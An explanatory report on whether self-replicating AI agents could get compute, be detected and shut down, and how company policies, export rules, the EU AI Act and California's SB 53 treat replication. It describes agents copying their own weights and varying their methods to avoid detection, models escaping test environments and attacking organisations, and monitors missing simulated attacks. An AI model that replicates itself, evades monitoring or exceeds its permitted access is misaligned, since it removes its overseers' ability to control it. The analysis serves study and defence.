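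The proposal has not become a rule. AGORA lists it as not enacted, and the latest step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* is the end of the public consultation on April 29, 2024. American cloud providers may check identities for commercial reasons, but the proposal does not require them to while it remains unenacted.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

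American export controls long restricted who could receive an advanced chip but not who could use one over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, concluded in 2009 that they did not cover providing cloud computing, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A company in a restricted country could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not have imported without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

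A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

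"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 and an A100 about 5,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s. The table applies these scores to the model sizes used earlier.

| Model | Cards for one copy | Share of the threshold |
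|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 1 A100 | 0.04% |
| 122 billion parameters | 2 H100s | 0.3% |
| 1 trillion parameters | at least 13 H100s | 1.7% |
| 5 trillion parameters | at least 63 H100s | 8.3% |

Even with the largest model in the table, it would take thirteen copies to pass the threshold. A population of agents with $100 million a year could rent enough chips, but to pass the threshold the chips would have to be in one data centre or several linked ones. Even then, the rule would apply only if the compute was for a company from one of the listed countries. An agent has no headquarters, and an exporter trying to comply would have no reason to look into an agent posing as a small business in Ohio.

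The rule could help indirectly. Data centre operators will need to know who owns their customers, and Morrison Foerster advises them to reassess how they investigate customers. Some may decide to collect ownership information from everyone, which would make it harder to rent hardware under a false identity. Others will check only customers large enough to approach the threshold, which would never include a single copy of an agent.

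Another US rule, from January 2026, does require identity checks, but only as a condition of licences to export certain AI chips to China. The recipient must use what BIS calls "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and users whose ultimate parent companies have their headquarters there. These conditions might expose an agent that tried to rent one of the licensed chips, but they don't cover the much larger number of chips elsewhere.

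Broader controls have stalled or disappeared. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval to export AI chips to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The November rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export category for some model weights. BIS had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Neither the draft rule nor the Diffusion Rule would have required vetting of people who rent a single card, though the Diffusion Rule did cover some model weights, which a replicator needs.

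### Chips that report where they are or what they do

Some proposals would make hardware easier to monitor. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, proposed that advanced chips must have a way to verify their location before they can be exported. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. If the message and reply together take 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

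Location checks are aimed at smuggling. They could show that a shipment meant for Malaysia had ended up somewhere else, and they might help investigators find a replicator that had bought its own data-centre cards and hidden them. But if an agent rents a card or breaks into a machine that has one, the card stays where it is supposed to be, and its reported location would not reveal the agent's use of it.

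Reporting what a chip is doing would be more relevant, but is technically harder. Researchers are working on ways to verify AI workloads, mainly so that countries could check whether others were keeping an agreement to pause or limit training. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today". Until they are, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down.

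Even finished tools might not detect a replicating agent. Under a pause on training, inspectors would want to confirm that a data centre was doing only inference, which is all a running copy of the agent does. To detect the copy, they would need to know which model was running and on whose behalf, and that would intrude much more on every other customer. A developer could reasonably accept the first kind of inspection and refuse the second.

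A rule designed to prevent autonomous replication would apply to customers of any nationality before they rented even one large GPU, and would cover access to capable models through an API. It would burden ordinary customers more than any US measure now in force, to protect against something that has so far happened only in experiments. It also would not cover hijacked consumer devices like the TV boxes in the Kimwolf botnet, whose owners are unlikely to notice what is running on them.

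## Could running copies be found and shut down?

A copy that got past every provider's checks would still need a machine, and its activity there would leave traces. Whether people could shut down all the copies depends largely on how fast they notice those traces compared with how fast the copies replicate.

### What a running copy leaves behind

| Trace | Who could see it | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|
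| A very large file transfer | The network's owner | An engineer installing a model |
| Processors busy day and night | The machine's owner or cloud provider | A customer-service chatbot |
| A new inference server | The machine's owner | A developer trying out a model |
| Scanning of nearby machines | The network's owner | A security team's own checks |
| An unexpected bill | The account holder | A growing business |

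Air and colleagues list the first four as signals their agents produced, but the agents varied their methods. They moved the 119 GB of Qwen weights with several tools, and in some runs they chose, unprompted, to download the files from Hugging Face instead. They also set up each copy with different folders, scripts and settings, so a defender who searched for an exact match to one copy could miss the next.

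Scanning is probably the most distinctive of these traces, because a server that only answers requests doesn't normally probe neighbouring machines. But a copy that rents its hardware doesn't need to scan, and would show up mainly in processor use and bills.

Even complete records don't guarantee detection. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks. In ten trials, the monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught only eight every time. Anthropic ran the test on its own systems, where it can see far more than an outsider could.

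### How fast copies spread and how fast people notice

Each copy in the Palisade experiments took 30 to 60 minutes. For cheap household devices, Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. The security company Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, found that intruders in its 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*. (Air and colleagues used an older figure of 10 days.)

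Espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days. One backdoor, hidden on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software, lasted nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find an intruder like that, they can't tell how it got in. If the intruder were a replicating agent, they would also have lost the record of where it sent its copies.

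Mandiant's figures cover organisations that could call in investigators. The owner of a hijacked TV box has no security team and may never notice. At the other extreme, AISI's staff spotted their misbehaving agents in July after three days, then stopped them within about an hour.

### A simple model of growth and removal

Suppose each copy makes *b* new copies a day on average, and defenders remove a fraction *r* of the existing copies each day. The number of copies, *N*, then changes at the rate

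dN/dt = (b − r)N.

If each copy makes an average of *b* new copies a day and copies are removed at a rate of *r* per copy per day, the population grows when *b* is larger than *r* and shrinks when *r* is larger. The average copy lasts 1/*r* days and makes a new copy every 1/*b* days, so growth stops when the average copy is removed before it can replace itself.

A doubling time of three days is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate. Without removals, that gives a *b* of ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.23 a day, so each copy makes a new one about every 4.3 days on average. The population therefore shrinks if the average copy lasts less time than that.

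Mandiant reports a median, which is lower than the average because a few intrusions last very long. In this model, an average of 4.3 days corresponds to a median of exactly three days, so the median time to removal has to be shorter than the doubling time.

| Median time to removal | What the population does | 100 copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Never removed | Doubles every 3 days | 102,400 |
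| 14 days | Doubles every 3.8 days | about 23,000 |
| 4 days | Doubles every 12 days | about 570 |
| 3 days | Stays level | 100 |
| 2 days | Halves every 6 days | about 3 |

If removal took Mandiant's 14 days, it would hardly slow the spread. Cutting the time to removal from four days to two would change the outcome completely. At the laboratory's speed, the same rule would require the average copy to be removed within 30 to 60 minutes if every replication attempt succeeded. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded about a third of the time, which would extend the limit to 1.5 to 3 hours if failed attempts took as long as successful ones. Human responders could rarely work that fast, so only automatic shutdown would help.

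The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Targets run out.** The Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached over 90% of the vulnerable servers within ten minutes. After that it had almost nothing left to infect.
- **Some copies are harder to find than others.** Defenders remove the conspicuous ones first, so the survivors last longer than the average suggests.
- **Removals come in batches.** One patch or one closed account can eliminate thousands of copies in a day.
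- **Cleaned machines can be infected again** if nobody repairs the flaw.

It also assumes that each copy works alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, drop that assumption. In each round of their model, all *N* agents make one joint attempt to gain resources. If it succeeds, the population grows by a fraction κ, and a fraction μ is lost either way. The population grows when the chance of success is above μ/κ. That chance rises with *N* because more agents can search more possibilities, so a small population can die out while a larger one of identical agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

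In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to sustain themselves. Each doubling of the population cuts the remaining chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but the population still reaches the takeoff threshold at about 463 agents. That threshold is very sensitive to the parameter for the benefit of collaboration, which is 0.035 in this example. Halving it to 0.0175 raises the threshold to about 13,400 agents, and doubling it lowers the threshold to 86. Nobody has measured this parameter for replication, and Crawley and Tanaka say their model can't establish whether any current population is near a threshold. They also hold the loss rate constant, although a larger population would probably attract more attention.

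The paper mainly recommends that developers test larger groups of agents gradually, since a safe result with 16 agents is little evidence that 10,000 would be safe. The threshold would also help defenders. If they could reduce a collaborating population below it, the remaining copies would dwindle without anyone having to find them all.

### What stopped earlier worms and botnets

| Outbreak | What defenders did | What happened afterwards |
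|---|---|---|
| Conficker, November 2008 | Microsoft had released a patch in October. From February 2009, companies and domain registries blocked the web addresses its operators needed to send commands | The operators abandoned it, but nearly a million machines were still infected in 2015 |
| GameOver Zeus, disrupted June 2014 | An FBI-led operation took over the links between infected computers, which had no central server | Infections fell 31% in about a month, and a new variant appeared that July |
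| Mirai, 2016 | Investigators identified its creators, who pleaded guilty in December 2017 | Others kept building botnets from its published code |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Marcus Hutchins registered a web address that acted as an off switch | A variant halted production at the chipmaker TSMC in August 2018 |
| Emotet, disrupted January 2021 | Police in eight countries seized its servers and used them to send out an update that removed it in April | It was back by November |

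Defenders regularly broke up large malware outbreaks, sometimes within hours, but they rarely eliminated one. Cleaning infected machines was the slowest part. Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied Conficker in 62 countries and found no visible effect from national campaigns to help people clean their machines.

The successes mostly depended on something the infected machines shared, such as a web address, a set of servers or a way of finding one another. AI agents might share much less. A reader's comment under *ai worm* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, quotes the Toronto researchers as saying that "no single point of control can be taken offline" to stop their worm. That is true of its decision-making, but most of its copies relied on a model running on another machine, so shutting down the few machines that ran the model would have disabled those copies.

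Patching is also less dependable than it was. According to the same comment, a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya had been available for months before either worm struck, so owners who had installed it were protected from that route of attack. Kutscher now estimates that attackers start exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch exists. An agent that can find a different way into each machine would make patching even less dependable.

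The most worrying difference from Conficker is that a single surviving copy of an agent could start the growth again if it had its own weights. The machines still infected with Conficker were fairly harmless because nobody could send them commands, but an agent with its own weights doesn't need commands. Cutting communications would only stop copies of such an agent from cooperating.

### Looking for copies from outside

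Most of the traces described so far are visible only to the owner of a machine or network. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked how much outsiders could detect from open sources, meaning information that anyone can lawfully collect. They interviewed 14 practitioners in security, intelligence and AI safety, and published their proposal in June. It rates 12 observable traces for feasibility and value, and gives priority to three kinds of monitoring:

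- collecting conversations that users publish, in which an AI system deceived someone or refused to comply;
- using public records of web addresses, security certificates and hosting to spot unexpected connections or replication;
- comparing what a system tells its operators with what it actually does.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents involving deployed AI systems, using conversations that users published. These reports are good evidence of how deployed systems behave, but they are unlikely to reveal a copy running quietly on a stolen server, because it has no users to post its conversations.

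The second kind of monitoring, which looks for unexpected connections or replication, is the weakest of the three. Bollinger and colleagues rate its feasibility as low, rising to high only if regulators grant access to private data. That rating is hard to reconcile with their statement that outsiders can do all three kinds of monitoring with existing methods.

Bollinger and colleagues place more confidence in what they call the inference chokepoint. The most capable agents send each step of their reasoning to one of a few large providers, so traffic to those providers could reveal them. This would work for an agent that calls a commercial model, but not for a copy that runs its own weights, because it sends no such traffic. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines.

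Interviewees thought some behaviour was more telling than timing. They recommended looking for agents that do far more than a task requires, or that use a government hacker's skill on a trivial goal. They gave constant activity at inhuman speed a low rating because it is easily imitated. None of these signs has been tested on a confirmed case, and the paper describes its methods as exploratory. The international monitoring body it proposes, funded independently of the AI industry, seems most useful for spotting trends and persuading regulators to open private records, but would be too slow to catch a copy that reproduces every hour.

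### Plans for an emergency

Finding a copy helps only if somebody has the authority and means to act. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no shared view of the warning signs among governments and companies. It recommends agreed criteria, regular exercises, incident reporting channels, and containment measures that developers prepare in advance.

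In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants acted as a US National Security Council committee responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Above all, they needed to establish who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it. A government that mistook a self-directed agent for a foreign state's weapon could retaliate against the wrong party.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. For the second group, the only useful preparation is to make society harder to attack.

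Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity:

**Electromagnetic pulses.** The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space could damage electronics on the ground. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. Buildings would shield many computers, but the power grid might fail. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for an attack.

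The most practical way to shut down the internet would be to disable the 13 root servers of the Domain Name System, which translates web names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an agent that had stored the numerical addresses could still connect. Physically disconnecting the network would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Either way, the copies would still be running, and people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet.

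Another option is to release other AI programs, some to compete with the rogue AI for computing power and others to hunt it down. Vermeer considers both approaches speculative, and the released programs could themselves get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, but this applies to an extreme scenario. Vermeer deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but thinks they would probably be better whenever responders can identify specific targets. Responders could probably identify such targets if the copies were running on a few thousand rented GPUs.

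Improved off switches may help in some cases. Axios describes a Salesforce product that blocks an agent's credentials and a 2024 Center for a New American Security proposal for chips that stop working without a valid licence. The Salesforce product is designed for agents that a company runs itself. The chip proposal would not affect chips already sold without the feature, and a hijacked chip might still have a valid licence.

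### Unstoppable or fragile?

Futurism quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, as warning that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to switch off because it could spread its weights across thousands of machines worldwide. Zhou and Freeman make a narrower claim: they expect a replicator on household devices to be slow but hard to shut down.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, told the newspaper Ladish spoke to that the results might look far less frightening in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring". Watkins argued in Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too much hardware.

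Running copies of large models could probably be found and shut down. Copies that need several data-centre GPUs can run in relatively few places, and the owners of these expensive machines have good reason to check what is running on them. The copies could spread quickly at first, but they would soon run short of suitable machines, and a few cloud companies could shut down many of them at once.

Small models on household devices would be harder to eradicate, but they would be easily interrupted. Zhou and Freeman needed fifteen TV boxes to run one mid-sized model. If each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen would be online at once only 46% of the time. An agent could keep spares, but then each copy would need more than fifteen boxes.

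No published experiment has tested replicating agents against defenders trying to remove them, so any estimate of the removal rate is a guess. The history of botnets suggests that defenders could greatly reduce a dispersed population but would struggle to find the last copies. If those copies could still replicate, defenders would have to keep removing them faster than they spread for as long as any survived.

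## What do company policies and laws require?

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, the main binding rules on advanced models, require large developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model, protect its weights and report some incidents. Neither law bans an agent that can copy itself. The developers had already written their own rules on replication, and three of the leading developers have since loosened theirs.

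### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to applying stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities. Autonomous replication was one of the capabilities that triggered AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 4.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) changed the replication trigger for ASL-3 into a checkpoint, reached when a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and aim to have ASL-3 security more or less ready, but reaching the checkpoint did not make any safeguard compulsory. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had originally chosen replication to try "to establish some threshold" while it learned more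 about the threats. It had since decided that replication, at the levels it first had in mind, did not require ASL-3.

Air and colleagues point out that Version 3.0 removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic (2026) announced that version on February 24 and did not explain this change separately. It gave three reasons for rewriting the whole policy: tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report needs outside review only in certain circumstances. A later revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8 and has the same structure.

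### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) put autonomous replication in a new group of "research categories". The company tracks three other areas more strictly: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of these, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it, and at the "Critical" level it needs them during development too. Research categories have no such levels, and OpenAI only works on threat models and tests for them, so an ability to replicate can't by itself delay a release.

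OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which of these criteria replication failed to meet. Its earlier results gave little cause for alarm, since GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed some substeps of OpenAI's replication tasks but scored 0% over 100 trials.

Google DeepMind also dropped its threshold for replication. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, included a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Version 2.0, published in February 2025, removed that level. The September 2025 version covers models that might undermine human control but has no separate threshold for replication.

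The Shanghai AI Laboratory still treats replication as a separate risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists it as one of seven key areas, alongside cyber offence and collusion between agents. But this is a research programme and doesn't oblige any company to hold back a model.

### Was it right to drop the trigger?

The companies had a reasonable case in 2024, because the best agents could not replicate and an agent that only copies itself does less harm than one that helps somebody make a weapon. Anthropic turned on ASL-3 safeguards for other reasons in May 2025, so the old trigger would have changed little for its leading models after that.

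The case has since weakened. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as version 3.0, succeeded in 81% of its Palisade runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4. Anthropic could not have known this result, which appeared in May, but it shows how quickly "the levels we initially considered" went out of date.

Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous also applies less to replication than to biology, the example Anthropic used. A laboratory trial with human volunteers can take so long that newer models are released before it ends. A replication test takes hours and ends with a yes-or-no check of whether the copy responds. Some ambiguity would remain, because nobody has run such tests against defended machines.

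OpenAI tracks hacking, which many replicating agents would need. But a hacking score doesn't measure the ability to install and run a large model, the step at which most of Opus 4's runs failed.

Some critics also noted that Anthropic's first policy aimed both to stop thieves and to contain models that might copy themselves out, while the 2024 version covered only security against theft. Version 2.2 then excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must cover. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger from models able to do its research was sabotage inside the company. That may be true, but it gives little weight to the risk that a model copies itself out.

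*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that a statement against Anthropic, organised that month by the Center for AI Safety, cited the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause from version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

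The companies' reasons justify retiring a threshold set in 2023 with little evidence, but not going without one now that agents can complete the whole sequence in a laboratory.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act mentions replication in recital 110, which lists risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'". Recitals explain a law but create no duties. The duties are in Article 55, which has applied since August 2, 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These providers must:

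- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The European Commission considers the EU AI Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover agents, which have no category of their own in the Act.

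The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 is more specific, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and it lists self-replication among the possible sources. Its security chapter treats a model that copies out its own weights as a kind of insider threat. Signatories must report such a breach within five days of learning of it.

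OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the safety part of the Code, so they have to consider replication again, although the Code doesn't specify which safeguards are required at a given success rate. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the Code and California's law. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so replication can be a required assessment under one and a research topic under the other.

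### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information by late September. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

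Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that OpenAI and Anthropic were under scrutiny over the attacks. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the European Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Five days earlier, the Commission had called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue a formal alert, which lets the Commission evaluate a model and demand changes.

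The Commission had still not opened a formal investigation on December 6. It had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, as quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected investigations to open in December or January. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, but the reports of coming investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

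OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. However, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier incident, in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

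### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

All these incidents happened during internal tests, and Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is on the market or in service. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents. The Act is hardest to apply to models that a company never meant to release, such as the main model in OpenAI's incident. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", so using its powers on unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

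The Commission says a provider's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On that view, a company could break the law by assessing risks badly during its own research. This works well for a model that eventually goes on sale, because the provider's duties then also cover its development. It is less clear how those duties could begin for a model that is never sold.

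The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial to gather data and check that a system meets the rules. An accidental escape doesn't obviously fit that definition, even if the test reaches Hugging Face's servers.

According to Apollo Research, training and testing a model would be exempt, but deploying it in any way would not, even if only the company's own staff use it in their daily work. Apollo Research is somewhat uncertain about how this applies to general-purpose models. The distinction may matter more for replication than the outcome of the current inquiries, because a rogue internal deployment could easily start with an agent that a company already uses for its own research.

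Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the powers are sufficient but the AI Office needs more resources and political backing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests checking whether the companies kept their promises under the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. This seems a stronger basis for enforcement than the unreleased model itself, because both companies also sell models that the Act plainly covers.

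### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

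SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also covers a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and is clearer on this point than the EU Act.

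California's reporting duty is narrower than the Code's. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A theft of weights or a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury. If a model copied itself to an outside server and hurt nobody, a signatory of the Code would have to tell EU regulators within five days but might not have to tell California. It would have to tell California if the model had deceived its developer to get past monitoring in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

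New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks. There is no comparable federal law.

### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in September 2024, describes a future risk of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication" and seeking control over humans. This addresses autonomous replication more directly than anything in SB 53. The framework and its second version, issued in September 2025, are both guidance, but binding rules may follow. China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026).

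### Promises

The earliest government-backed promise came in July 2023, when seven American companies told the White House that in their safety tests they would pay attention to whether models could "make copies of themselves". They also promised to protect unreleased weights.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including several Turing Award winners, proposed a red line that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". Later that year, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University announced that models had crossed it. The researchers had told the agents to replicate, so whether the models crossed the line depends on what counts as approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), who include two of the Fudan researchers, return to the scientists' warning in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* and find the criteria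 for meaningful approval unclear.

The newest commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If those standards cover agents inside the companies, auditors could check the protections on model weights, which outsiders have so far been unable to verify.

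### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Testing | Security | Reporting | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (voluntary) | No replication threshold | Published goals | Public risk report every three to six months | Required in some circumstances |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Replication is a research topic | Safeguards depend on the tracked categories | Findings with each major release | Mainly an internal advisory group |
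| EU AI Act (binding) | Systemic risks | "Adequate" protection of model and infrastructure | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The Commission can evaluate models |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary to sign) | Loss of control, including self-replication | Thieves, insiders and models that copy themselves out | Five days for stolen or self-exfiltrated weights | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
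| SB 53 (binding) | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Unreleased weights | 15 days, usually only after injury or death | None required, but companies must describe any they use |
| China's framework (guidance) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | None required |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Same | Same | Outside auditors by December 31, 2026 |

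The two binding laws may not cover the models that have copied their own weights. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each training token. Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens. If the 27-billion-parameter model from the Palisade study was trained on the same number, its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half the EU threshold and 6% of California's. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and can consider the model's autonomy and access to tools when it decides. California's law has no such option, so a small model could become good at replicating itself without ever being covered.
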